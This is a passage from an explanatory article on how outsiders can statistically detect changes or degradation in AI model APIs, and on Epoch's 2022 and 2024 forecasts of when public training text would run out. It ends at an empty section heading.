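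The same explanation came up in May 2026, when users reported that GPT-5.5 had got worse. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), praised the team for taking such reports seriously even when users turn out to have merely got used to "the current level of magic". This time there was a problem to fix. OpenAI's status notices, copied in Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), record a mitigation about eight hours after the first notice and a full recovery a day later, but give no cause. OpenAI opened another investigation on October 27, and its first notice, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), also gave no cause.

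Released services sometimes get worse, usually for days or weeks, and users are often the first to notice. But the number of complaints is a poor guide to the size of the problem. Complaints about Opus 4.7 continued into May 2026, according to AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, weeks after Anthropic had removed the length limits. The confirmed cases are also a biased sample, because they include only faults that a developer found and chose to disclose.

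### How an outsider can test for change

The simplest way to check whether a chatbot is getting worse is to save a set of questions with known answers, ask them at regular intervals and compare the scores. Anyone can do this, but it takes more questions than most people expect.

Suppose a model gets 80% of a certain kind of question right, and a tester wants to notice if this falls to 75%. With 100 newly drawn questions in each round, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the variation due to chance, is

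$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.75 \times 0.25}{100}} \approx 0.059$$

or 5.9 points. A real drop of 5 points would be lost in the noise.

To do better, the tester has to decide how often to risk a mistake. A common choice is to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and to ask for an 80% chance of catching a real drop. The drop must then be about 2.8 standard errors, so the number of questions needed in each round is

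$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times (0.16 + 0.1875)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

Using the same questions in both rounds is more efficient, because questions that the model gets right both times or wrong both times add no noise to the difference. Suppose 8% of the answers change from right to wrong and 3% change from wrong to right. The net drop is still 5 points, but the tester now needs only about

$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times (0.08 + 0.03 - 0.05^2)}{0.05^2} \approx 340$$

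questions. Running the test every week brings another problem. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the tester should expect two or three false alarms a year from a service that never changes, so it makes sense to repeat the test before announcing a decline.

The same arithmetic helps to explain why Anthropic's evaluations missed the routing fault. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Even if all of those requests had failed, a score of 80% would have fallen only to about 79.4%, and detecting that drop would take roughly 62,000 new questions in each round. But the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a conversation had reached the wrong server, later messages were likely to go there too. A user could therefore get poor answers for a whole session while the average score hardly changed.

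Another approach is to compare samples of the model's output without scoring them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected several answers to each prompt from a trusted reference and from the service under test. The reference can be a public copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date. They then compared the answers in pairs and counted the positions at which both had the same token. If $s_{PP}$ is the average match between two reference answers, $s_{QQ}$ the average match between two answers from the service, and $s_{PQ}$ the average match between one of each, the distance between the two sources is

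$$s_{PP} + s_{QQ} - 2s_{PQ}$$

If two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, and answers from different sources match at only 9, the distance is $12 + 12 - 18 = 6$. If the service were identical to the reference, all three averages would be about 12 and the distance would be close to zero. To see whether 6 could be due to chance, the tester pools all the answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the distance. If fewer than 5% of these splits give a distance of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the two sources differ.

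Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered themselves. They used 25 short passages from Wikipedia as prompts and let the models continue each for up to 50 tokens. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting compression or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words). It was much weaker at detecting a mild form of compression that stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. It could also detect that a model had received extra training on computer code, even though the prompts were unrelated to code. This supports the view that fine-tuning a model for one purpose tends to affect its other behavior.

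In the summer of 2024, they then audited companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models. Meta had published the weights, which provided a trustworthy reference. The audit covered 31 endpoints, each being one company's access point for one model, and cost less than a dollar per endpoint. The test flagged 11 of them, whereas its 5% false-alarm rate would produce only one or two flags by chance. Some endpoints differed more from Meta's version than a completely different model would. The test does not identify the cause, which could be compression, a watermark or an error in the provider's software.

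The weights of a closed model such as GPT-4 are not public, so outsiders can look for changes only by comparing its current output with older samples. They therefore have to start collecting samples before a change happens.

Chauvin and colleagues made continuous monitoring much cheaper by using "logprobs", the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens. Some APIs return these on request. The researchers sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded the logprobs of the most likely candidates. These values vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, partly because a server processes many users' requests together. The method therefore averages each token's logprob over several requests and tests whether the averages have changed by more than chance would explain.

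Most ordinary training changes all of a model's weights a little, so even this tiny prompt can reveal the change. In experiments with altered versions of five open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It separated altered from original models slightly better than 100 repeated algebra questions did, although the margins of error overlapped. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly samples would cost $0.14 with logprobs, compared with $146 with the method of Gao and colleagues and $332 with the algebra questions.

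Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes, spread over 29 of them. Their method relies on logprobs, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a popular gateway to many providers, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a method for the rest, which searches for "border inputs", prompts for which two or more first tokens are almost equally likely. At a low temperature, a very small change in the model can change which of these tokens it returns. The tester needs to see only the tokens, and the method costs about one-thirtieth as much as comparable ones.

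These sensitive tests show that a service has changed, but not whether it has become worse, which is what most users want to know. The service could have improved, or the provider could have bought new chips. To find out whether it has become worse at a particular job, the tester still needs scored examples of that job. The tests also cover only the route they use to reach the model. All three of the 2026 faults in Claude Code left Anthropic's API untouched, so even a perfect monitor of the API would have missed them.

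### Why drift hurts people who build on a model

A person chatting with a model can reword a question when the answer disappoints, but a company that has built the model into its software may send it thousands of prompts a day, and nobody reads most of the replies. The company's programmers will have spent a long time finding wording that works, and an update can undo that work. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Scientific American that developers come to trust a certain behaviour, and when it changes without their knowledge, the whole application "starts misbehaving". This can happen even when the change doesn't make the model worse, as with the formatting marks GPT-4 put around its programs in 2023.

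A chatbot can also get worse by becoming slower. In *Severe regression in GPT-5 Codex performance*, a user at a pharmaceutical company described preparing a demonstration for management in which each step took two minutes. After OpenAI released an update the day before the demonstration, each step took twenty minutes.

Developers can partly protect themselves by staying on one snapshot until the company retires it and running their own tests before they move to the next. Willison complained in the summer of 2023 that OpenAI published too little about its changes for anyone to build dependable software on its models. Researchers can't repeat an experiment on a model version once the company has withdrawn it. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a regulator who assesses a model once has no practical way to check that the API keeps serving the same one.

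## Why did a 2022 forecast say good text would run out before 2026?

The idea came from *chinchilla's wild implications* (2022), a blog post in which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that a shortage of training data would soon hold back large language models. *Chinchilla Scaling* notes that the post relied on the loss formula from the Chinchilla experiments, with the values that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted.

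Gopher, the model that Chinchilla beat, shows how the formula leads to this conclusion. With the fitted values, adding parameters to Gopher could have lowered its loss by at most about 0.05, while training it on more text could have lowered it by up to about 0.25. Like Gopher, many other large models of the time were trained on only about 300 billion tokens, so they had the same problem.

The remedy was to train on more text, if developers could find enough. According to Villalobos and colleagues, nostalgebraist estimated that the stock of good text could train a compute-optimal model at most 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. At 20 tokens per parameter, that model would have 112 billion parameters and train on 2.2 trillion tokens, or about 1.8 trillion words. It would need 2.6 times Chinchilla's compute. Google's PaLM had already used more than four times Chinchilla's compute by April 2022,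 according to Epoch AI's table of models. If nostalgebraist was right, there was already too little good text to make optimal use of the largest training budgets.

*Chinchilla Scaling* later found that the original fit of the formula was poor, so the 0.05 and the 0.25 are rough. The argument doesn't depend on that fit alone, because the other two methods in the Chinchilla study also indicated that text should grow in step with parameters. The estimate of the stock of text was more doubtful. Villalobos and colleagues set out to improve it and to work out when demand would catch up.

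### How they counted good text

Nobody had a direct way to measure the quality of text, so Villalobos and colleagues looked at what developers chose to train on. The usual sources were books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia, code and selected web pages, all of which had passed some filter for usefulness or quality. Reviewers check scientific papers, volunteers keep correcting Wikipedia, and developers often picked web pages because Reddit users had upvoted links to them. The researchers used text from such filtered sources as their working definition of high-quality text, while admitting that it was imperfect. The definition depends on where a text comes from, so it includes dull papers and may miss brilliant posts on obscure blogs.

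The researchers then examined three datasets: The Pile, which is public; MassiveText, which DeepMind used to train Chinchilla; and the dataset used to train PaLM. About half of a typical dataset was text from the web. Books made up 15–20%, scientific papers 10–20%, and code and news less than 10% each.

Three of these ingredients were possible to count, at least roughly:

- **Code:** GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, had archived 21 terabytes of public projects in 2020. Another archive held 13 billion files, which at 5 kilobytes each makes 65 terabytes. Most of the space in such projects goes to old versions of the same files, so the researchers kept only about a quarter. They counted 200 billion "words" per terabyte. These steps give roughly 1 to 3 trillion words, and the range they adopted was wider, from 320 billion to 4.2 trillion.
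- **Scientific papers:** There were about 114 million papers in English on the web in 2014. The researchers estimated that the number had since grown by half, to as many as 170 million. At 6,000 words each, they put the total at 600 billion to 1 trillion words.
- **Books:** One estimate started from a million books published in 1996 and assumed growth of 4% a year, which gives 2.6 million new books a year by the early 2020s. ("But I don't trust this estimate," the appendix adds.) The other started from the 12 million e-books in Amazon's Kindle store and the 20 million books in the Internet Archive's digital library. The researchers averaged the two approaches, assumed 100,000 words per book, and arrived at 620 billion to 1.8 trillion words.

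They did not count good web pages at all. Instead, they assumed that books, papers and code would make up 30–50% of a high-quality dataset, as in the existing ones, and scaled up the total. If the three came to 3.6 trillion words and made up 40% of the dataset, for example, the whole dataset would contain

$$\frac{3.6}{0.4} = 9 \text{ trillion words}$$

The 2022 forecast's central estimate was nine trillion words of good text, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. That is about five times what nostalgebraist's limit implies. By the Chinchilla rule, it is enough to train a model with about 560 billion parameters, eight times the size of Chinchilla.

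The 30–50% assumption is the weakest step. It makes the 9 trillion an estimate of how large a dataset developers could build with the 2022 mix of sources, not of how much useful text exists. Books, papers and code limit the size of that dataset, because web text is plentiful. The researchers estimated that Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, held about 96 trillion words. A developer who could find the best tenth of it would have more text than the entire high-quality stock. If books, papers and code needed to make up only 10% of a good dataset, the same 3.6 trillion words would support a dataset of 36 trillion.

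The stock of high-quality text also grows, but slowly. Professionals write much of it, so Villalobos and colleagues assumed that it would grow with the world economy, at 4–5% a year. The growth in scientific publications was consistent with this.

### From a stock to a date

Demand for training text was growing much faster than supply. *Trends in training dataset sizes* (Villalobos and Ho, 2022) examined the datasets behind 79 language models and found that dataset size grew by about two-thirds a year. The forecast used a doubling time of 15.8 months, with a range of 11.2 to 20.9. The largest dataset had about 2 trillion words, not counting repeats.

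These figures are enough for a simple version of the forecast. The stock of 9 trillion words was 4.5 times the largest dataset, and

$$\log_2(4.5) \times 15.8 \approx 2.17 \times 15.8 \approx 34 \text{ months}$$

Counting from October 2022, demand reaches the stock of good text in August 2025 under the central estimate. The date is May 2024 with the low estimate of 4.6 trillion words and November 2026 with the high estimate of 17 trillion. Allowing for growth in the stock delays the central date by only about three months, to November 2025.

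From then on, datasets could grow only as fast as the stock, at 4–5% a year. They would take about 16 years to double, up from about 16 months.

The forecast date changes little with the amount of good text available. Twice as much would have lasted only 16 months longer, and ten times as much, 90 trillion words, would have lasted until about January 2030. A rough count of e-books could therefore support a fairly precise date. For the same reason, the date depends heavily on the assumption that datasets would keep growing at the same rate.

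The paper's own dates are earlier than the simple sum suggests. Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways. The first assumed that datasets would keep growing as they had in the past. For the second, they started from a forecast of the compute available for the largest training run and used the Chinchilla rule to calculate the best amount of text for it. They preferred not to rely on the first projection alone, because an unusually fast rise in compute had driven the past growth. The table gives their median dates, with 90% ranges in brackets, and 2024.5 means the middle of 2024.

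| What runs out | If datasets keep growing as before | If datasets grow with compute |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.55–2025.75) | 2024.1 (2023.2–2025.3) |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 (2028.4–2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6–2048.9) |
| Images | 2046 (2037–2062.8) | 2038.8 (2032–2049.8) |

The starting point probably explains why the first projection gives 2024.5 and not August 2025. The record of about 2 trillion words was already more than a year old in October 2022. The largest language dataset Villalobos and Ho found had 1.87 trillion words and was used for Google's FLAN, a model from September 2021. Epoch AI's table lists a dataset of about the same size for Alibaba's M6-T, from March 2021. The same calculation gives August 2024 starting from FLAN and February 2024 starting from M6-T, and the paper's median falls between the two. This explanation is a reconstruction from the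 published figures, as the researchers did not explain the difference.

A similar reconstruction works for the second projection. PaLM's compute would have been enough for a compute-optimal model trained on about 2.9 trillion tokens, or 2.3 trillion words. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives Epoch's estimate that training compute doubles about every five months. The compute-optimal amount of text grows with the square root of compute, so it would double every ten months. Starting from April 2022, two doublings would bring demand to about 9 trillion words in December 2023, close to the paper's date of 2024.1.

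The dates for low-quality text are later because there is far more of it, including social media posts, ordinary web pages and, in some of the estimates, recorded speech. Villalobos and colleagues combined five estimates and got a range of 70 trillion to 70 quadrillion words. They thought a single rich company such as Google could probably get about 100 trillion. Reaching 10 quadrillion would take a worldwide effort to record everyone's text messages, phone calls and video meetings, which they did not expect people to accept. The two projections start out close together and diverge later, so they nearly agree on the date for high-quality text but differ by eight years for low-quality text.

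The largest image dataset had 3 billion images, while the estimated stock was in the trillions. The researchers had spent less time on this estimate and were less confident in it. They also did not try to separate out high-quality images, because they had no good way to identify them.

The paper gives different dates when summarising these results. High-quality text runs out "before 2026" in the abstract, "by 2026" in the conclusion, and between 2023 and 2027 in the list of main findings. Low-quality text runs out between 2030 and 2050 in the abstract but between 2030 and 2040 in the conclusion. For images, the usual range is 2030 to 2060, though the list of findings extends it to 2070. The differences are small for such an uncertain forecast, but they could leave readers with quite different dates. Both medians for high-quality text were in 2024, so 2026 was not the central estimate but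 roughly the date by which the researchers were almost sure that demand would have caught up, if the trends continued.

### What the forecasters expected to happen

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Will we run out of ML data?*, a summary that Epoch published in November, that all their conclusions relied on "unrealistic assumptions". They had assumed that trends in data use and production would continue and that nobody would make a major advance in data efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from a given amount of text. They estimated about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040.

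The 20% estimate is compatible with the paper's forecast that high-quality text would "almost surely" run out before 2027 if current trends continued, because the two are about different events. The paper's forecast is about when the projected size of training datasets would exceed the stock of high-quality text. The 20% is the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth in training compute by 2040, after allowing for everything developers might do about a shortage. Someone could consistently have been 95% sure that text would run out by 2026 on current trends and 80% sure that a lack of data would not significantly slow scaling by 2040.

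The 20% was an informal guess. Epoch polled some of its staff and took the geometric mean of their answers, which gives more weight to low guesses than an ordinary average does. If three people had answered 5%, 20% and 80%, the geometric mean would be 20% and the ordinary average 35%. The summary omits how many people answered and how much they disagreed.

The forecasters doubted their projection partly because raw text had never been scarce, so researchers had had little reason to use it efficiently and there were probably easy improvements to find. A program called EfficientZero, for example, had already learned to play Atari games from far less experience than earlier programs needed. Developers might also learn to pick out good text from low-quality sources automatically, which would undermine the 30–50% assumption. Text written by models could make the stock "virtually infinite", although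 the forecasters were unsure how useful it would be or what it would cost. Models that learn from images and video as well as text would have more data to draw on.

Some of the other caveats describe events that could delay the date without any progress in AI. Chip shortages or a loss of investor interest would slow the growth of compute, and therefore the growth in demand for text.

The scaling laws could also turn out to be wrong, as they had before. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended making models five times larger for each tenfold increase in compute, and the Chinchilla result later increased the amount of text needed. A footnote in the paper mistakenly says that Kaplan and colleagues recommended five times as much data, and that the Chinchilla result cut this to three times. The mistake does not affect the forecast, because the projection used the correct rule.

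### How the forecast reached the public

Most readers learned of the forecast second-hand, often with the date changed. MIT Technology Review's report, which Digital Scholarship excerpted, said that the text could run out "as early as 2026", presenting a date near the end of the researchers' range as its beginning. In June 2024, the Associated Press story *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data* (O'Brien, 2024) described the old forecast as a 2026 cutoff.

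Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, used the medians instead. It said that computer scientists could deplete the stock of high-quality text by 2024, which meant within months of the report's publication in April 2024. It reprinted Epoch's table with the 90% ranges, and it suggested text written by models as a possible solution before describing the problems with that. But its section on the subject left out the warning about unrealistic assumptions and the 20%, which are in the second and last paragraphs, respectively, of the Epoch summary it links to.

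These omissions changed how readers understood the report. Writing in The Information, Stephanie Palazzolo summarised it as a forecast that high-quality text would "likely" run out that year, called the timeline worrying, and wrote that language models might soon hit a "quality wall". She added that there was evidence things were not so bad. The forecast had included much the same caveat 17 months earlier.

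Other accounts kept more of the uncertainty. *Will We Have Enough Data?*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, opened by warning that a shortage could cause trouble "as early as this year". But it gave the full range of 2023 to 2027, called the estimates very imprecise, and said that better data efficiency and model-written text, among other things, could make them wrong. The Conversation said the situation might not be as bad as it seemed, and suggested that developers could use publishers' archives and books from before the internet. It also reported that "low-quality" images would run out between 2030 and 2060, although the researchers had not sorted images by quality. Neither article mentioned the 20%, the only figure that showed how worried the forecasters were.

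By the time the Stanford report made headlines, Epoch had changed its mind. *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (Quach, 2024) reported that same week that Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, had told Semafor there would still be enough public text "five or six years from now". Sevilla said that training datasets were growing by 200% a year, about three times the rate in the 2022 paper. That growth alone would have brought the date forward, but his view of the supply had also changed. He was now less sure that developers needed to train only on high-quality text, and thought that broader kinds of text might be enough to keep scaling going. Two months later, Epoch's revised forecast moved the central date to 2028.

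## Why did the 2024 estimate move the date to between 2026 and 2032?

On June 6, 2024, Villalobos and colleagues published a revised forecast that put the stock of good text at about 300 trillion tokens, up from about 10 trillion in their 2022 estimate. They now expected demand to catch up with the stock in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. The old medians had been in 2024.

Thirty times as much text delayed the date by only four years because demand was also growing faster. In the 2022 paper, datasets doubled every 15.8 months, and at that rate a thirtyfold increase in text would last about six and a half years. In the 2024 paper, they grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, or doubled every nine and a half months, so the same increase would last just under four years.

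### Why ordinary web pages now counted

The 2022 forecast had assumed that books, papers and code would make up 30–50% of a good dataset, so the supply of these limited the whole. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, tested whether a model needed them at all. They took pages from Common Crawl, deliberately left out Wikipedia and other sources with a good reputation, and cleaned the rest in three stages:

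- They blocked 4.6 million fraudulent or adult sites, extracted the main text of each page without its menus and advertisements, and kept only pages in English. This left 48% of the pages.
- They dropped pages that looked like spam, such as lists of keywords, and deleted stray lines such as "3 likes". This left 23%.
- They removed near-copies of other pages, and any passage of more than 50 tokens that also appeared elsewhere. This left a little over a tenth.

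The result, called RefinedWeb, had 5 trillion tokens from a single archive and in a single language. That is almost half of the 2022 stock of good text.

To test RefinedWeb's quality, the researchers trained identical small models on different datasets and compared their accuracy on six sets of questions, most of them multiple-choice. With 1 billion parameters, the model trained on RefinedWeb scored 56.2%, compared with 53.4% for The Pile, which mixes web pages with books, papers and code, and 52.7% for the uncleaned web text. The order was the same with 3 billion parameters. Models with up to 7 billion parameters, trained on 350 billion tokens of RefinedWeb, then matched GPT-3 models on a larger set of tasks.

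The cleaning seems to have mattered more than the source. When Penedo and colleagues put The Pile through similar filters and removed its duplicates, the score of the small model trained on it rose to 55.2%, which closed about two-thirds of the gap. The models were also small, GPT-3 was three years old by then, and the six tasks involved no programming, so I would not conclude that books and papers add nothing. But the forecast depended only on the weaker claim that developers who run short of books can use well-cleaned web pages without ending up with a much worse model. The makers of the Falcon models acted on that belief and took 84% of their 3.5 trillion training tokens from the web, according to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023).

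Villalobos and colleagues therefore stopped estimating a separate stock of high-quality text. They instead estimated how much text the web contains and how much would remain after cleaning.

### Counting the web

Google doesn't publish the number of pages in its index, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated it from search results with a method other researchers had developed. They measured how common various words are in RefinedWeb, picked 100 words ranging from common to rare, and looked up how many results Google reports for each. For example, if a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages.

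The estimates from the 100 words varied widely, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1,200 billion. The researchers used Google's interface for programmers, but the ordinary search page shows only about half as many results for the same words. They didn't explain which count is more accurate, so the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two for this reason alone.

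An average page has about 7,000 bytes of text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. This gives

$$\frac{250 \times 10^{9} \times 7{,}000}{4} \approx 4.4 \times 10^{14}$$

or about 440 trillion tokens. The published median is 510 trillion, with a range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. It is probably higher than the simple product because the researchers combined whole ranges of values and not just the central ones.

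The same arithmetic gives about 130 trillion tokens for Common Crawl, which has 75 billion distinct addresses. At the high end, Epoch AI's follow-up to the forecast, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, estimates 3,000 trillion tokens for the whole web if private text is included.

Two adjustments turn the 510 trillion into the effective stock. First, developers throw away most web text, and Villalobos and colleagues assumed that 10–40% would be good enough to keep. The RefinedWeb results fit this range, since filtering and removing duplicates left about a quarter of the English text. Second, Villalobos and colleagues multiplied the stock by 3 to 5, because earlier research had suggested that a model can train on the same text several times and still learn nearly as much from each pass.

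Keeping 20% of the text and using it four times gives

$$510 \times 0.2 \times 4 \approx 410 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

The least favourable values (10% and three passes) give about 150 trillion tokens, and the most favourable (40% and five passes) give about 1,000 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues gave "on the order of 300 trillion" as their central figure, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Using 400 trillion instead of 300 trillion moves the final date by only about four months.

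### When demand reaches the stock

The largest known datasets in early 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens. The dataset for Meta's Llama 3, released that April, was at the top of this range. As in 2022, the forecasters projected demand in two ways, but this time they combined the two with equal weight into a single forecast.

One projection extends the past growth of datasets, 2.4 times a year. Starting from Llama 3, the time until a dataset reaches 400 trillion tokens is

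$$\frac{\ln(400/15)}{\ln 2.4} \approx 3.75 \text{ years}$$

which gives January 2028. With a stock of 300 trillion, the date is September 2027.

The other projection starts from compute. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the stock is enough for a compute-optimal training run of $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. The Chinchilla rule confirms this:

$$D \approx \sqrt{\frac{20 \times 5 \times 10^{28}}{6}} \approx 4.1 \times 10^{14}$$

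This is 410 trillion tokens, which is closer to the rough calculation above than to the round 300 trillion. Epoch AI found that training compute had grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010. GPT-4 used about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 2023, and at that rate of growth a model would use $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP in mid-2028. The two projections agree closely, as they did for high-quality text in 2022.

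In the follow-up, Epoch AI reached a slightly later date with simpler assumptions. It assumed that developers would train on the whole indexed web once, without filtering or repeating any text. The indexed web had about thirty times as much text as the largest datasets, and increasing a model's parameters by the same factor would raise the compute needed 900 times. With compute growing fourfold each year, Epoch AI expected developers to reach this limit in about five years, around 2029.

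Uncertainty about the stock explains only part of the 80% interval. If datasets keep growing by a factor of 2.4 each year, a stock of 100 trillion tokens would last until the middle of 2026 and a stock of 1,000 trillion until early 2029. The dates between 2029 and 2032 probably come from scenarios in which demand grows more slowly, for example because companies can't get enough chips or money.

### How far each assumption moves the date

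As in the 2022 forecast, even large errors in the stock have a modest effect. If the stock is $k$ times as large as expected, the extra time in years is

$$\frac{\ln k}{\ln 2.4}$$

Doubling the stock of text would delay the date it runs out by $0.69/0.88 \approx 0.79$ years, or about nine and a half months, so a second web as large as the first would add no more than that. Ten times as much text would delay the date by a little over two and a half years.

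The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. It starts from the simple version of the forecast, in which Google indexes 250 billion pages, developers keep 20% of the text and use it four times, and the web doesn't grow. Those assumptions give a date of January 2028.

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Google indexes 100 billion pages | 13 months earlier |
| Google indexes 1,200 billion pages | nearly 2 years later |
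| Developers keep 10% of the text | 9–10 months earlier |
| Developers keep 40% of the text | 9–10 months later |
| Three passes | 4 months earlier |
| Five passes | 3 months later |
| One pass | 19 months earlier |
| The web grows 10% a year | 5–6 months later |
| Developers also use non-public text | about 18 months later |
| Developers overtrain fivefold | about a year earlier |
| Developers overtrain a hundredfold | about 3 years earlier |
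| Datasets grow 2.7 times a year | 5 months earlier |
| Datasets grow 3.7 times a year | 15 months earlier |

Overtraining has the largest effect on the estimate. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter, which is about eleven times the Chinchilla ratio. With the same training compute, Meta could have trained a better model with about 230 billion parameters on 4.6 trillion tokens, but it would have cost more than three times as much to run per generated token.

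Villalobos and colleagues asked how far a company would take this if it wanted the highest profit. Writing one token takes about $2N$ FLOP for a model with $N$ parameters, and training takes $6ND$. If a company sells $I$ tokens at a price of $P$ each, with the price measured in units of compute, its profit is

$$I(P - 2N) - 6ND$$

The best model size depends on how strongly customers respond to price and quality, which the researchers had to guess. If a 1% price cut raises sales by about 1.1%, it is best to stay close to the Chinchilla ratio. If the same cut raises sales by about 2%, it is best to overtrain about fivefold, and developers would use the full stock by 2027. In the researchers' most extreme case, where customers respond more strongly to both price and quality, it is best to overtrain about a hundredfold, and developers would use the full stock by 2025. This last case shows that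 the forecast could be off by years even if the count of the web were perfect.

**Non-public text** is a large reserve but hard to measure. The researchers estimated how much people had written on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit, and divided each figure by the site's share of web traffic. Facebook's 100 trillion tokens and 3.6% of traffic suggest a total of about 3,000 trillion tokens on closed platforms. The figures for Reddit, an open site included as a check, suggest 140 trillion. The geometric mean of the four estimates was 760 trillion. The researchers estimated that private messages would add about 50% to the combined total for the indexed web and closed platforms. With both closed platforms and private messages included, the total is 3.7 times the indexed web alone, which gives the delay of a year and a half.

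The appendix converts an average message of 5.66 words to about 4.5 tokens, but at 0.8 words per token it should be about 7. Correcting this mistake would add only two or three months. In any case, the researchers thought developers were unlikely to use private text at scale. Using it would expose people's secrets and create legal problems, and competing companies hold different parts of it.

**The growth of the web** is hard to measure. The number of internet users was rising by about 1.8% a year and the number of Wikipedia pages by 2.6%, but Google's index had fluctuated for a decade without a clear trend. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that old pages may be disappearing about as fast as new ones appear, since studies find that 2–16% of links break each year. Google may also be limiting its index to the pages it finds most useful, or the index may miss growth outside the West. The 2024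 estimate allowed for growth of 0–10% a year. Even 10% growth makes little difference to the date, because demand for text grows much faster.

**The growth rate of datasets**, which the forecast puts at 2.4 times a year, is uncertain. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* gave 2.7 for frontier language models. A separate Epoch AI trend page, which covers language models going back to 2010, gives 3.7. Using 3.7 would bring the date forward to October 2026, a larger change than halving the stock would make. I think the growth rate deserves more doubt than the count of web pages, because a small error in it affects every year of the projection.

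The table also shows how much of the revision comes from assuming that developers can train on the same text more than once. If they could use each page only once, the date would fall in the middle of 2026. The share of text they keep affects the date less, although the researchers had little evidence for choosing any particular value between 10% and 40%.

### What the model leaves out

The forecast counts all text on the public web, whether or not a developer can get it. Google's index has 250 billion pages, but a company that relied on Common Crawl would have less than a third as many and would run out of text about 16 months earlier. BigDATAwire also reported that the people who create and collect web data were increasingly restricting its use for training.

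Copyright could limit access further, though Epoch AI doubted that it would remove much text overall. Individual bloggers would struggle to prove that a model had trained on their work, and suing would be expensive. Large publishers can afford to sue, but they can also sell licences, as The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media did to OpenAI. Copyright would mainly restrict books and news. If RefinedWeb is a good guide, losing some of this text would not change the date much, but it could make models less reliable on subjects that the open web covers badly.

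The forecast is about human text, but a count of indexed pages also includes pages written by AI. By early 2024, OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day, according to Epoch AI. That is more than 36 trillion a year, or about 7% of the estimated size of the indexed web. Most of it probably stayed in private conversations. But as more of it reaches web pages, the web can keep growing while the amount of new human writing does not, and developers will have to spend more effort telling human and AI text apart.

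The model also treats tokens in all languages as interchangeable. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, so a developer who wanted only English text would run out about 11 months earlier. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* gives a similar ratio, with a count of English web text that would double if it included other languages. The true share of English on the web is disputed. One observatory of online languages put it at about 20%, which would mean that Common Crawl greatly underrepresents other languages. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the web would then be up to 2.25 times as large as they had estimated, which would move the date about 11 months later. For languages with few speakers, the shortage may have begun long ago.

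The forecast also excludes images and video. Comparing them with text requires a guess about how much a model can learn from a picture. Epoch AI counted each image or second of video as 22 tokens, and estimated that the internet has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Together they amount to roughly 400 trillion tokens, almost as much as the text on the indexed web. By the arithmetic above, adding them would delay the date by less than a year even if models learned as much from pictures as from words, which is doubtful.

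### Why the authors expected developers to cope

Developers could still improve their models after using all the text, by adding parameters without adding data. Villalobos and colleagues call this undertraining, the opposite of overtraining. Using the Chinchilla loss formula with corrected values and a fixed dataset of 300 trillion tokens, they calculated that undertraining could match the gains from up to 100 times more compute under normal scaling, but would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute. Progress could continue this way for another three to six years, slowing until it levelled off.

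Tamay Besiroglu, one of the forecasters, was fairly pessimistic about this stage. He told the Associated Press that there is "a serious bottleneck here", because developers who run short of data can't scale up their models efficiently (O'Brien, 2024, *The AI gold rush is hitting a 'bottleneck' that could spell disaster*). Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who wasn't involved in the study, replied that developers don't necessarily need ever larger models and could train more specialised ones.

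The study's conclusion was more hopeful than the coverage suggested. Villalobos and colleagues wrote that progress beyond 2030 would require new methods, and named three candidates: text written by models, learning from other kinds of data, and learning more from the same amount of text. They expected these efforts to succeed, mainly because AI companies were spending far more on compute than on data, and a shortage would give them a strong incentive to move money and researchers to the problem. That incentive makes a solution more likely, but it doesn't show that any of the three methods would work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, held a similar view, and put the chance that a lack of data would stop models from scaling at about 10%, according to BigDATAwire.

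## Has public human text run out?

Good text ran out in the spring of 2024 by the 2022 forecast's definition, but it hasn't run out yet by the 2024 forecast's definition. The largest datasets that developers have disclosed come to only about a tenth of the stock as the 2024 forecast defines it.

### How the 2022 forecast turned out

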